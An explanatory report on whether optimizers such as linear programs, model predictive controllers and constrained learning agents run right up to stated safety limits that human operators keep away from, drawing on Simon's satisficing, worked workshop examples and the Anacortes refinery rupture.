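# Satisficing People and Boundary-Seeking Optimizers: Whether AI Systems Use Up Safety Margins That Human Workers Keep

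## The question and the terms it needs

Many jobs involve getting as much of something as possible while staying within a limit. People and computer programs often treat that limit differently, which may matter for safety as companies give more of this work to AI systems. Suppose a chemical plant has a heated vessel that makes more product per hour the hotter it runs, and a written rule sets a maximum temperature. An experienced operator runs it several degrees below the maximum, though no rule requires this. The shift meets its quota and the alarms stay quiet, so the operator has no reason to try for more. A program instructed to maximize output subject to the written maximum would raise the temperature to that maximum and hold it there, because any lower temperature would reduce output. Both obey the rule, but the program removes the margin that the operator had left in case the written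 maximum was too high.

Process engineers know this contrast well. Emerson's *Making Advanced Process Control Practical* (2013) describes plant operators as having a comfort zone away from the limits, while performance is best as close to the limits as safety allows. Emerson sells control systems, so it has an interest in describing caution as lost money, but the underlying claim is standard. Roffel and Chin's *Constraint Control* also states that a process runs best near a constraint. The open question is how far the contrast applies to AI systems in general, including those that learn their behavior instead of following an engineer's equations.

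### Objectives, limits and margins

The program's task has a standard mathematical form. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe describe an optimization problem as a quantity to minimize and a list of limits. The solution is the choice that gives the smallest value of that quantity while satisfying every limit. (Maximizing output is the same as minimizing its negative.) The quantity is the *objective*, here product per hour. The choices that satisfy every limit form the *feasible set*, here all temperatures up to the maximum. A temperature just below the maximum is as acceptable as one far below it, and only the objective distinguishes them.

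The *stated limit* is the maximum as someone wrote it down or typed it into the program. It is *binding* when the chosen solution is exactly at the limit. Nocedal and Wright's textbook chapter *Theory of Constrained Optimization* calls such a limit "active" and a limit with room to spare "inactive". So the temperature limit is binding for the program but not for the operator.

An optimizer stops short of a limit when going further would worsen its objective. Control Global's *Risky Business* gives the example of an Alaskan crude pipeline with heating elements. Warmer oil flows more easily, so it can be pumped faster for more profit, but heating costs and corrosion also rise with temperature, and at some point the wear on the equipment can outweigh the extra throughput. If the objective counts the corrosion, profit peaks at some temperature, and an optimizer stops there even if the rules permit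 more heat. The vessel program behaves as it does because its objective leaves out the damage that heat can do, so only the stated limit prevents that damage.

A *margin* is the distance between where a system operates and a limit, so the limit has to be specified. The operator's few degrees are a margin to the stated limit. They are also an *informal margin*, which no rule requires but people keep out of habit, caution or because they haven't searched for a better setting. A machine's settings can also contain informal margins. On one refinery unit, according to an article in the trade magazine PTQ (2022), operators and engineers had to adjust the bounds inside the automatic controller to stay conservatively within the operating limits. A controller that runs exactly to such a bound still has room beneath the official limit, as long as nobody resets the bound.

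An *optimizer* is any procedure or agent that searches for the choice with the highest value of its objective. The operator is closer to what Herbert Simon (1978), the economist who introduced the term, called a *satisficer*, someone who forms an aspiration about how good an option should be, searches until one meets it, and stops. The operator's aspiration level is the quota.

That definition does not involve danger. A satisficer who starts with a cool vessel and warms it until the quota is met will stop short of the limit if the quota is modest, but one who takes over a vessel already running at the limit and meeting quota will leave it there. The margin is a by-product of the starting temperature and the quota. Simon noted that aspirations rise in an environment that offers many good options and fall in a harsher one, so an easy year of production can bring a higher quota and a hotter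 vessel. The two labels do not separate people from machines, since an operator on a steep production bonus may optimize and a program with a stopping rule can satisfice.

### When the written limit is in the wrong place

The *true limit* is the point at which harm actually begins. An optimizer works with the stated limit because that is the one it was given. If the vessel's true limit is slightly below the written maximum, the program is already doing damage and the operator is not, though neither can detect this. The operator is doing damage too if the true limit is far below the maximum.

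Equipment can fail within limits that engineers considered safe. On April 2, 2010, a heat exchanger at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, burst and killed seven workers. In *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014), the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) traced the rupture to hydrogen that had entered hot carbon steel and cracked it from within. Refiners guard against this damage with the Nelson curves, which George Nelson first drew in 1949 from industry experience. Each curve marks, for one kind of steel, the combinations of temperature and hydrogen pressure above which the damage can occur, and engineers expected none below it. The CSB's computer reconstruction put the part that burst below the curve for carbon steel, and the coldest damaged region as much as 120 °F below it. These figures are estimates because Tesoro had no instruments measuring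 the conditions at that exchanger. The CSB also counted at least eight recent refinery incidents with damage below the same curve.

The curve was weak for reasons that would apply to many written limits. It was based on reports that companies volunteered, with loosely defined operating conditions, and nobody found Nelson's original data after his death. It also left out important factors such as stress in the steel, the type of weld and the years in service. The American Petroleum Institute (API), which publishes the curves, had warned in a 2008 technical report that a simple boundary between safe and unsafe conditions "should not be expected." In the same report, it observed that companies had become less conservative in using the curves, pushing equipment up to them for economic reasons. The curve's errors did less harm while plants ran well under it, and people removed that protection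 without any AI by running equipment closer to the limit. This is the mechanism at issue here.

Correcting a stated limit is slow. The API's 2016 edition listed 13 new failures below the old carbon-steel curve and added a lower curve for steel that had not been heat-treated after welding. The CSB objected that the new curve still permitted conditions under which the Anacortes exchanger had cracked. It had asked instead for a ban on carbon steel above 400 °F and 50 pounds per square inch of hydrogen pressure.

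Anacortes does not vindicate cautious operators, because informal margins cover only small errors. Tesoro's own procedures called for an inspection when equipment came within 25 °F of the curve, but an error of up to 120 °F exceeds that allowance plus any few degrees an operator might add by habit. Informal margins can also hide errors. The curves are drawn just below the failures that companies have reported, so a region where few plants have operated for long yields few failures, and the curve there may look sound until a plant begins operating in that region.

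### Speed, sharpness and tolerance

"Using up the margin" can mean three different things, and an argument about one of them often passes for an argument about all three.

*Speed* is how quickly a margin shrinks. For the vessel, a temperature log is enough to measure it, by plotting the gap to the stated limit against the date and finding how long the gap takes to halve. For an AI system in training, time could be measured in training steps. The choice of unit matters because a controller that adjusts the heating every minute makes more adjustments in a day than a manager who reviews targets each quarter makes in a career. The controller could therefore be far faster per month but no faster per decision. Margins also shrink under human control. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) described whole organizations migrating toward the boundary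 of safe operation under pressure to cut cost and effort.

*Sharpness* is how tightly operation clusters at the limit once it has settled. It can naturally be measured by the average gap to the stated limit and the spread around that average. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a similar measure for agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward while keeping a running cost, such as contact with hazards, under a budget. Their "boundary proximity" is the absolute difference between the agent's measured cost and its budget, and they believe no earlier work in their field had reported it explicitly. It has two drawbacks as a safety measure. Because it ignores the sign, an agent that goes over budget by some amount gets the same score as one that stays under by that amount. And because the cost is averaged over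 many runs, an agent exactly on budget can still go over on a large share of them. For the vessel, a better measure would be the signed gap at each moment.

*Tolerance* is how large an error can be before harm follows. It depends on the true limit, so it can't be measured from a log of distances to the stated limit. Measuring it requires introducing errors on purpose, in a simulator or on a test rig, and finding the size at which damage starts. The errors might be a thermometer that reads low, a feed hotter than expected, or a maximum set too high.

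Safety also depends on what happens just past the limit. Roffel and Chin separate hard constraints, which operators must not or physically cannot cross, from soft ones, which a process can approach from either side. Rasmussen argued that when designers widen a margin, people adapt and use the new room, so safety depends on how well the system recovers from a slip. If the redesign also makes loss of control more abrupt, it can leave the system less safe. Automation such as model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans its moves with a model of the process, can also weaken recovery. A practitioner quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* says that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move the controls once MPC goes out of service.

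A system can be high on one of these measures and low on another. A workforce might take twenty years to reach a limit and then stay right at it, while a learning agent might finish training in an afternoon and stop with a third of its budget unused. The Anacortes exchanger was nowhere near sharp, since some of its damaged steel was far below the curve, yet it had no tolerance left. Conversely, a controller can run right at its stated limit and still have tolerance if engineers set that limit well below the true one and added a quick shutdown.

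ABB, another vendor, points out that MPC reduces the variation in a process, which lets engineers choose set points closer to the performance boundaries. A controller that holds the vessel's temperature steady just under the maximum may exceed it less often than an operator who keeps a lower average but lets the temperature vary more. This improves safety if the maximum is right, but if it is too high, the controller keeps the vessel above the true limit all day.

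### Two starting positions

On one view, stronger optimization uses up every safety margin that reduces what the optimizer is trying to maximize. If a process runs one degree below its maximum allowed temperature, and one more degree would yield more product, then the cooler setting is not the best one allowed. Fan and colleagues prove a version of this for learning agents, in an idealized setting with finitely many situations and actions: if every way of acting that would earn the most reward without a limit exceeds the limit, then every best way of acting within the limit reaches it exactly. A weak search may miss the better setting, and a stronger one is more likely to find it, so on this view more capable AI means thinner margins.

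There is older evidence that calculation shrinks buffers. Simon reported "some agreement" that formal procedures for deciding when and how much to reorder had significantly cut the average inventories of American firms. Spare stock is a margin against surprises in demand, but it costs money to hold. Smaller stocks need not mean more shortages, since some firms may have been holding more than they needed.

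The opposing view starts from that possibility. People set their margins by habit and comfort, and may leave more room for small dangers than for large ones. A program with an estimate of the uncertainty can calculate how large a margin to keep, and keep a larger one where less is known. Rasmussen's work on human workers gives this view some support. He suggested that working close to a boundary everyone can see may be safer than demanding excessive margins that decay unpredictably under pressure.

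People who hold this view add that trained AI systems are not exact optimizers anyway. In a simulated navigation task, Fan and colleagues found that two existing training methods left agents well inside the cost budget, while their own method kept the cost near the limit and earned the most reward. This result comes from one task, and they do not claim the ranking holds elsewhere. It is also awkward for people who hold this view, because a margin left by imperfect training lasts only until the training improves. Fan and colleagues treat the unused budget as a defect, and their method includes a term that pushes the agent toward the limit from inside.

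Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can supply the estimate of uncertainty that the calculation needs. At Anacortes, the 25 °F inspection rule was an allowance for uncertainty, and by the CSB's estimates it was several times too small. A program that treated it as a safety margin would have run the exchanger 25 °F under the curve, at a higher temperature than steel that was already cracking. A human crew working from the same curve did not avoid the accident either. Simon held that a decision-maker with limited knowledge can find either the optimum of a simplified world or a satisfactory answer in a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. A single written maximum simplifies the world in this way, and the danger of running right up to it depends on what it leaves out.

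## 1947 to 1963: Linear programming and satisficing

Linear programming, the mathematics of running right up to a limit, began as a military planning tool. In 1947 George Dantzig was a mathematician at the Pentagon, where colleagues had challenged him to speed up the U.S. Air Force's planning of deployment, training and supply. Dantzig recalled in *Linear Programming* that planners then had no explicit goal to maximize. They used ground rules issued by people in authority to arrive at one workable plan among an astronomical number. He thought they worked this way mainly because nobody could compute a best plan. For example, there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to assign 70 people to 70 jobs, far too many for any machine to compare one by one.

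By mid-1947 Dantzig had decided to replace the ground rules with an explicit objective. In an interview with INFORMS, a professional society for operations research (*George Dantzig*), he confirmed that the model dates from June and the simplex method, his procedure for solving it, from August. *George B. Dantzig* (Cottle, 2024) warns against crediting him with the idea of an objective function. His innovation was to use one in military planning.

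Ground rules may include safety margins that nobody has recorded as limits. Suppose a supply office loads its trucks two-thirds full because it always has. If a planner replaces that habit with the objective of moving the most tonnage per trip, the spare third disappears unless someone adds it back as a constraint. Dantzig worried more about the opposite mistake. He thought ground rules were at best a means to an end, and complained that people confused them with the end. For example, a Navy man asked how to win a war might answer, "Build battleships."

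Herbert Simon knew linear programming when he proposed that people settle for good enough, and he used it to explain the idea. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, whom Dantzig consulted in June 1947, introduced the new models to younger economists, including Simon, who then contributed to the field's first conference in Chicago in 1949. McSweeney (2010) recounts in *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that Simon first proposed his idea in a 1953 study for the RAND Corporation, where Dantzig also worked by then, and published the polished version in 1955.

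### The optimizer's plan

A small example shows how the two approaches treat a safety limit. Suppose a workshop makes x batches of one product and y batches of another each day. A batch of the first earns 3 and a batch of the second earns 2. Every batch takes one unit of staff time, and the workshop has 10 units. The work also exposes people to a solvent, 2 units for each batch of the first product and 1 for each batch of the second, and a safety rule caps the total at 15. The problem is then:

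- maximize 3x + 2y
- subject to x + y ≤ 10 (staff)
- 2x + y ≤ 15 (safety)
- x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

This is a *linear program*, meaning that the objective and the limits are all sums of fixed multiples of the variables. Twice as many batches earn twice as much and cause twice the exposure. On a graph, the feasible set is a four-sided figure with these corners:

| Corner (x, y) | Value | Unused staff | Unused safety allowance |
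| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| (7.5, 0) | 22.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| (5, 5) | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | 20 | 0 | 5 |

The best corner is (5, 5), which earns 25 and uses up both limits. No other point in the figure earns as much, because every point is a weighted average of the corners. Since the objective is linear, the value at a point is the same weighted average of the corner values, and an average cannot exceed its largest number. For example, (4, 4) lies four-fifths of the way from (0, 0) to (5, 5), and it earns 20, which is four-fifths of 25.

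The argument works for any number of variables, provided the limits enclose the feasible set on all sides. It also covers many learning agents, because the constrained Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent with a cost budget, can be written as a linear program.

The simplex method uses this by moving from corner to corner. Starting at (0, 0), it can raise x, which earns 3 per batch, until it reaches the safety limit at (7.5, 0). It then moves along the safety limit, where each added batch of the second product requires giving up half a batch of the first, for a net gain of 0.5, until it reaches the staff limit at (5, 5). Moving further along the staff limit would lose money, so it stops there. Other methods move through the middle of the feasible set but end at the same plan when there is a single best one, so the plan sits on the limits because of the objective and not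 because of how the simplex method searches.

The best corner does not always use up the safety allowance. If the first product earned only 1.9 per batch, the best plan would be (0, 10), with 5 units of the allowance unused. At 2.1 per batch, the best plan is (5, 5), with none unused. So a price rise of about a tenth uses up the remaining third of the allowance in one step. At the lower price, only a shortage of staff keeps the workshop away from the safety limit. Nobody chose that margin for safety, and hiring one more person would reduce it from 5 units to 4.

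### Shadow prices and the Kuhn-Tucker conditions

The *shadow price* of a limit is how much relaxing it by one unit raises the best attainable value. Raising the safety cap from 15 to 16 moves the point where the two limits cross to (6, 4), which earns 26, so the cap's shadow price is 1. Raising staff from 10 to 11 instead moves the crossing to (4, 7), which also earns 26, so the shadow price of staff is also 1. These prices hold only within a range. Once the safety cap reaches 20, the workshop can put all its staff on the first product, and raising the cap further adds nothing.

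The shadow price is also the cost of keeping a margin. Keeping one unit of the safety allowance in reserve means running (4, 6) and earning 24 instead of 25, a loss of 4 percent. The same price measures how much a manager could gain by persuading someone to loosen the rule.

Kuhn and Tucker's *Nonlinear Programming* (1951) gave general conditions for recognizing a best choice under limits, including cases with curved objectives and limits. Cottle (2012) notes that William Karush had produced the same result in his 1939 master's thesis at the University of Chicago, which is why many textbooks now add Karush's name.

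The conditions attach a price to each limit. Call the price of staff time u₁ and the price of the safety allowance u₂. For the workshop, a plan is best if some pair of prices meets all of these conditions:

- The plan respects the limits: 10 − x − y ≥ 0, 15 − 2x − y ≥ 0, and neither x nor y is negative.
- Neither price is negative: u₁ ≥ 0 and u₂ ≥ 0.
- No product earns more than the cost of what it uses: 3 ≤ u₁ + 2u₂ and 2 ≤ u₁ + u₂. For any product that the workshop makes, the two sides are equal.
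- Each price times the unused amount is zero: u₁(10 − x − y) = 0 and u₂(15 − 2x − y) = 0.

The last condition, *complementary slackness*, requires a limit's price to be zero if any of the limit is left over. (In borderline cases, the price and the amount left over can both be zero.) For an objective g(x) and limits written as fₕ(x) ≥ 0, the third condition is ∂g/∂xᵢ + Σₕ uₕ ∂fₕ/∂xᵢ ≤ 0, with equality wherever xᵢ > 0, and the fourth is uₕfₕ(x) = 0 for every limit h.

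At (5, 5) the workshop makes both products, so u₁ + 2u₂ = 3 and u₁ + u₂ = 2. Solving these gives u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 1, the same shadow prices as before. The corner (0, 10) fails the test. It leaves some safety allowance unused, so u₂ must be 0, and the second product then requires u₁ = 2. At those prices the first product earns 3 and costs only 2, so the workshop should make some of it. A plan strictly inside all the limits also fails, because both prices would have to be 0 while both products still earn money.

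Kuhn and Tucker described the leftover amounts as unused balances and the multipliers as prices. In these terms, any spare safety allowance in a best plan is worth nothing at the margin. That is correct within the model, which assumes that the cap of 15 is exactly right and that exposure below it does no harm. An engineer who wants spare allowance in case the cap is wrong has a good reason, but the model leaves that reason out. It affects the plan only if the engineer tightens the limit or changes the objective.

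Kuhn and Tucker exclude feasible sets with certain sharp cusps, where a best choice can fail their conditions. If the functions are curved, a choice can also meet the conditions without being the best. But meeting them guarantees a best choice if the objective and the functions that define the limits are *concave*, meaning that they never lie below a straight line drawn between two of their points.

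### When the best choice stops short of the limit

When Dantzig presented linear programming to a meeting of economists and statisticians in Wisconsin, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the world is nonlinear. The mathematician John von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf that people should use the model only where its assumptions hold. Dantzig later agreed that the world is nonlinear but pointed out that linear inequalities can approximate many nonlinear relationships. Hotelling's objection matters here because a nonlinear objective can make an optimizer stop before it reaches a limit, as with the heated oil pipeline.

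The simplest case is an objective that peaks inside the feasible set. Suppose the workshop's profit were 50 − (x − 3)² − (y − 4)², perhaps because larger runs of either product flood a small market. Profit is highest at (3, 4), which uses 7 units of staff time and 10 of the safety allowance. Kuhn and Tucker showed that shadow prices are zero for any best choice in the interior, so relaxing either limit here would change neither the best choice nor the profit.

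A cost that rises steeply before the limit can have a similar effect. Let m be the unused part of the safety allowance. Over the relevant range, the original workshop can earn at most 25 − m while leaving m unused. Suppose running close to the cap also causes stoppages that cost 1/m. The workshop then earns 25 − m − 1/m, which is highest at m = 1, so the optimizer chooses (4, 6) and stops one unit short of the cap, even though no rule requires a margin. If the stoppages cost four times as much, the best margin only doubles, to 2.

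A milder cost may not change the best plan. Suppose exposure costs the workshop 0.01 times the square of total exposure. At the cap of 15, the last unit of exposure adds about 0.3 to costs but lets the workshop earn 1 more, so the best plan remains (5, 5). Including a penalty for risk in a system's objective therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will be careful. The penalty creates a margin only if its slope exceeds the shadow price before the system reaches the limit.

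### Simon's model of search

Simon (1955) objected to models in which a decision-maker knows every alternative and can calculate which is best. He saw no evidence that people can do these calculations in choices of any complexity. In his alternative, the decision-maker divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Someone selling a house might count any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. The seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but buyers come one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each offer before seeing the next. When alternatives come in sequence, the decision-maker takes the first one that reaches the aspiration level, here $15,000. Simon named this procedure satisficing in 1956.

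The model saves a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in two test positions.

Simon also expressed the idea in terms of linear programming. Practitioners already distinguished between finding a feasible program and finding the best one, and he observed that requiring a certain payoff just adds another inequality. A workshop that needs to earn 20 adds 3x + 2y ≥ 20 to its existing limits. Any plan that satisfies them all will do, and the workshop doesn't need to check whether a better one exists.

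Simon's model also allows a separate aspiration for each thing a person cares about, which suits people who can't say how much salary they would trade for a better climate. A satisficer could then hold an aspiration for safety as well as one for earnings, and would keep a margin on purpose. In the basic model, whether a margin remains depends on which acceptable option the person happens to choose. Simon admitted that this choice is hard to predict, since no theory says in what order people examine the options. With a target of 20, the workshop could settle on (0, 10), which leaves a third of the safety allowance unused, or on (7.5, 0), which uses all of it.

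There is good evidence that people behave roughly like this. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews more than 60 years of research and describes several field studies. In one, nearly all the used-car dealers started with a high price and lowered it at fixed intervals until the car sold. In another, simple stopping rules (quitting after a fixed number of hours or a fixed income) predicted when most taxi drivers ended their shifts better than models of utility maximization did. Neither job involves the kind of safety limit this report is about.

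In a footnote, Simon described giving students and friends a business problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They disliked that option and were very reluctant to stay within the choices the problem allowed, so they kept trying to invent alternatives that depended less on the uncertain event. Simon called this crude empiricism, and it is only an anecdote, but it describes people who wanted more room for error than the problem gave them. Satisficing alone does not explain that. Some informal margins probably come from dislike of ruin and others from stopping the search early.

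### The satisficer's plan

The workshop example lets us quantify the second kind. Suppose a manager draws plans uniformly at random from the feasible set and accepts the first one that earns at least 20.

The acceptable plans form a four-sided figure with corners at (6.67, 0), (7.5, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10). The unused safety allowance at those corners is 1.67, 0, 0 and 5. We can average it over the whole figure by cutting the figure into two triangles, because the average of a linear quantity over a triangle is the mean of its three corner values.

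- The triangle (6.67, 0), (7.5, 0), (5, 5) has area 2.08 and an average unused allowance of (1.67 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.56.
- The triangle (6.67, 0), (5, 5), (0, 10) has area 8.33 and an average unused allowance of (1.67 + 0 + 5)/3 = 2.22.

Weighting by area gives (2.08 × 0.56 + 8.33 × 2.22)/10.42 ≈ 1.89. The manager leaves about an eighth of the safety allowance unused without having thought about safety.

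If the manager insists on 24, the acceptable plans shrink to a small triangle with corners at (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 3). The unused allowance at those corners is 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.33. The same method gives the other rows of this table. The number of plans drawn is the area of the whole feasible set, 43.75, divided by the area of the acceptable part.

| Aspiration | Share of feasible plans that meet it | Plans drawn on average | Average unused safety allowance |
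| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 5.95 |
| 15 | 57% | 1.75 | 3.54 |
| 20 | 24% | 4.2 | 1.89 |
| 24 | 1.1% | 87.5 | 0.33 |
| 24.9 | 0.011% | 8,750 | 0.03 |

As the aspiration rises, the satisficer's plan moves closer to (5, 5), the optimizer's corner. At an aspiration of 25, the two choose the same plan. They therefore differ in degree, and how much they differ depends on the aspiration level.

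These margins are also less dependable than the averages suggest. Suppose the rule limits exposure to 15 but harm begins at 14. The optimizer's plan is then always harmful. With an aspiration of 20, about 26 percent of the plans a manager might accept exceed the true limit. With an aspiration above 24, all of them do, because no plan with an exposure of 14 or less earns more than 24.

Artinger and colleagues report that firms search near what they already do and look further only if that fails, so drawing plans at random is unrealistic. A workshop that starts at (2, 2) and expands both products equally reaches 20 at (4, 4), with 3 units of the safety allowance unused, and 24 at (4.8, 4.8), with 0.6 unused. The numbers depend on the starting point, but here too a higher target leaves a smaller margin.

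### What moves the aspiration

In the 1955 paper, Simon called it a "vague principle" that aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) illustrates this with the house seller, who raises the minimum price after many appealing offers and lowers it after a run of poor ones. People can also change which options they consider, adding more when none is good enough. Simon thought these adjustments would make the satisfactory solution nearly unique. In the workshop, as the aspiration keeps rising, fewer plans remain acceptable, and all of them lie near the corner.

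How far the aspiration rises then depends on how much a person can search. Suppose a manager can examine 20 plans a month and the aspiration settles where about one plan in 20 meets it. That level is about 22.9, and the average unused safety margin there is 0.70. If software lets the manager examine 2,000 plans a month, the manager is still a satisficer following the same rule, but the aspiration settles at about 24.8 and the average margin falls by nine-tenths, to 0.07.

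Simon's appendix gives a more exact version of this, in which a seller calculates the best minimum price from the probabilities of future offers. The seller should accept an offer that is at least as good as what waiting would bring on average. If the workshop incurs a small penalty for each plan it examines, it should keep searching until the expected gain from examining one more plan is less than the penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, the best aspiration is about 23.6 and the average margin is 0.46. With a penalty of 0.00001, the best aspiration is about 24.9 and the average margin is 0.05. As Artinger and colleagues point out, optimal search often takes the form of a satisficing rule, so an aspiration level does not show that somebody has stopped optimizing.

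Simon doubted that real sellers could do this calculation, because it requires almost complete information about future offers. He thought they would start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust. But if people stay away from limits partly because searching for better options takes effort, cheaper computing should weaken that protection, even where people make every final decision. This is an inference from a toy model, and real plans may be hard to evaluate even when they are easy to generate.

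According to Artinger and colleagues, the theory of the firm that grew out of Simon's work holds that a firm's aspiration depends on its recent results, its earlier aspirations, and how well other firms are doing. They cite a study of news magazines in which firms mostly looked at their own past performance but began to watch competitors when close to bankruptcy. If one workshop installs an optimizer and earns 25, a struggling rival that had been content with 20 may decide that 20 is no longer enough. The rival's safety margin could then shrink even though it has not installed an optimizer.

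### Organizational slack

Satisficing leaves some staff time unused as well as the safety allowance. At an aspiration of 20, the randomly searching manager leaves an average of 1.28 of the 10 units of staff time idle. At 24, the average falls to 0.33. Staff could use this time to deal with a leak, although it looks like waste to an accountant.

Richard Cyert and James March, who worked with Simon at Carnegie, gave such reserves a central place in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They defined *organizational slack* as the difference between the resources a firm has and the payments it must make to keep its workers, managers, owners and other participants from leaving. Slack can take the form of generous staffing, comfortable budgets or prices lower than customers would accept. In their account, slack steadies the firm by absorbing gains in good years that would otherwise raise aspirations,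 and by giving the firm something to draw on in bad years so it can keep meeting the aspirations it has. They thought slack arose from bargaining and incomplete search, rather than from managers trying to steady the firm.

An unplanned buffer is easy to remove because nobody has written down what it is for. *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, a Drucker Forum essay on the history of lean management, describes how companies improved their short-term performance by cutting slack, then cut useful slack as well, which made their production systems more vulnerable to disruption. According to the essay, many managers recognized this only after the Covid shutdowns. The essay argues from experience and doesn't measure how much of the slack was useful.

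Slack is different from a safety margin, though it can help provide one. Spare staff can check equipment more often or start a risky new project. Osamu Suzuki, a management researcher at Kwansei Gakuin University, describes the evidence on slack and risky research projects as mixed. Some scholars he discusses argue that slack makes organizations seek more risk, because managers can use the excess without accounting closely for their choices.

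### When satisficing does better

So far the optimizer has earned more than the satisficer in every comparison, and the only argument for stopping early has been that a limit might be in the wrong place. Artinger and colleagues identify conditions under which satisficing can outperform optimizing by the optimizer's own measure.

They distinguish risk from uncertainty. Under risk, the decision-maker knows all the alternatives, all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Optimizing is then the benchmark, and satisficing usually does worse unless searching takes a lot of time, effort or money. Under uncertainty, nobody can list all the possible outcomes in advance. Other problems are well defined but too large for any computer to solve exactly. In these last two cases, no type of strategy is best in general, and a satisficing rule can beat a more complicated method.

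The explanation for the wins under uncertainty comes from statistics. When a model predicts something new, its expected squared error is the sum of three parts:

error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Bias is how far a model's predictions are off on average, and variance is how much they change from one sample of data to the next. A model with many adjustable parameters can have little bias, but with limited data its parameter estimates vary widely. A simple rule is off in a consistent way but may still have the smaller total error.

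In one study, a rule that chose between two options using only the best clue that distinguished them fit 20 sets of past data worse than multiple regression did, but predicted new cases better. Another study compared splitting money equally among the available assets with a standard method for calculating the best portfolio. For 25 assets, the method would need about 250 years of stock data to outperform the equal split. The equal split isn't strictly a satisficing rule, since it involves neither search nor an aspiration level, but the comparison shows how much data an optimizer may need.

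The workshop's optimizer has a similar weakness if it must estimate what each product earns. Suppose the first product really earns 2 per batch, but the estimate varies between 1.9 and 2.1 from month to month. The optimizer then switches between (0, 10) and (5, 5). Both plans really earn 20, so the accounts show no loss, but exposure to the solvent varies between 10 and 15.

In a comparison across 63 datasets that Artinger and colleagues cite, the advantage of simple rules disappeared as the amount of training data grew. An AI system with a lot of data might therefore estimate earnings better than any manager's rule of thumb. It may have much less data on where harm begins, because those data come largely from accidents and near misses, which are rare and badly recorded, as were the failures behind the Nelson curves. A simple rule with a generous allowance might work better there than a finely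 estimated limit. The studies in the review mostly measure predictive accuracy, so they do not settle whether it would.

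## 1970s to today: Automatic controllers in plants that operators ran below their limits

Oil refineries and chemical plants probably have the longest record of optimizers taking over from people at an operating limit. The usual optimizer there is model predictive control (MPC), which Shell Oil and the French firm ADERSA developed independently in the 1970s. The textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* (Seborg et al., 2011) cites a survey that counted more than 4,500 applications by the end of 1999, most of them in refineries and petrochemical plants. Operators can usually switch the controller off and run the same equipment by hand, so researchers can compare manual and automatic control at the same limits.

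### How the controller works

MPC relies on a model of how strongly and how quickly the plant responds to each adjustment. Engineers usually build the model from tests on the running plant, in which they change one setting at a time and record what follows. For the heated vessel from the first section, the adjustment is the heating and the main response is the temperature. The controller then repeats four steps, often once a minute:

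1. Predict. It uses the model and the latest measurements to calculate where the temperature will go if the heating stays as it is. If the last prediction was off by half a degree, it shifts the whole new forecast by half a degree.
2. Optimize. It searches for a sequence of heating changes that brings the predicted temperature close to a target, avoids large jumps in heating and keeps the prediction within the limits.
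3. Apply only the first change in that sequence.
4. Take new measurements and start again.

Planning many changes and then discarding all but one looks wasteful, but it means that every change uses the most recent measurement.

The limits in the second step apply to the predicted temperature, so if the model is wrong, the real temperature can exceed a limit even when the prediction stays within it. Engineers also tend to make limits on measured results soft, which means the controller can break them at a penalty, because after a large disturbance there may be no sequence of changes that meets them all. According to Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, industrial packages handle such conflicts by ranking the limits and dropping the least important ones until a solution exists. The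 plant's behavior after a large disturbance therefore depends partly on a ranking that an engineer set beforehand.

### Why the plant ends up at its limits

A separate calculation chooses the controller's target and pushes the vessel toward its maximum. The four steps alone would hold the vessel near 94 °C indefinitely if that were the target. In refineries the separate calculation is typically a linear program, the same kind of problem as the workshop example, with a price on each adjustment and an upper and lower limit on each variable. If the goal is to produce as much as possible, the objective is throughput alone. The best plan then lies at a corner of the feasible set, for the reasons given in the last section. The program recalculates its targets each time the controller runs, so when a change in the weather or the feed moves the best corner, the plant follows it.

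Elnawawi and colleagues contrast this with human operators of the same units, who typically keep a bigger safety margin and find it very hard to hold a plant at five, ten or more limits at once. On one unit at the Burnaby Refinery in British Columbia, the controller's model includes 64 measured results and 44 adjustments and known disturbances. No operator could keep dozens of readings just inside their limits every minute of a shift. So some informal margins come from limited attention, as well as from the caution and early stopping discussed earlier. A computer does not have this limitation, so this part of the margin can disappear even if nobody decided it was unnecessary.

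### Reducing variation, then moving the average

Steadier control lets engineers run a process closer to its limits. The industry argues that this does no harm, because when a process fluctuates less, its average can move closer to the limit without the process exceeding that limit more often. Control engineers call this "squeeze and shift". A typical case, from an article in the trade magazine Control, is a furnace that heats the feed to a reactor. Hotter feed reacts better, but the furnace's tube material limits the temperature.

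Suppose the vessel's temperature in °C is 60 + 0.4 × throughput, so that it reaches the stated limit of 100 °C at a throughput of 100 units. The operator keeps the average temperature at 94 °C and gets 85 units. Suppose the temperature is normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The operator's average is then three standard deviations below the limit, so the vessel exceeds the limit 0.13 percent of the time, or about two minutes a day. If the average were raised to 100 °C, the vessel would exceed the limit half the time.

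Suppose management accepts exceeding the limit 1 percent of the time. In a normal distribution, 1 percent of values lie more than 2.326 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 2 °C, the average therefore has to stay 2.326 × 2 = 4.65 °C below the limit. A deliberately calculated margin like this is called a *back-off*. If better control halves the standard deviation to 1 °C, the back-off also halves, to 2.33 °C.

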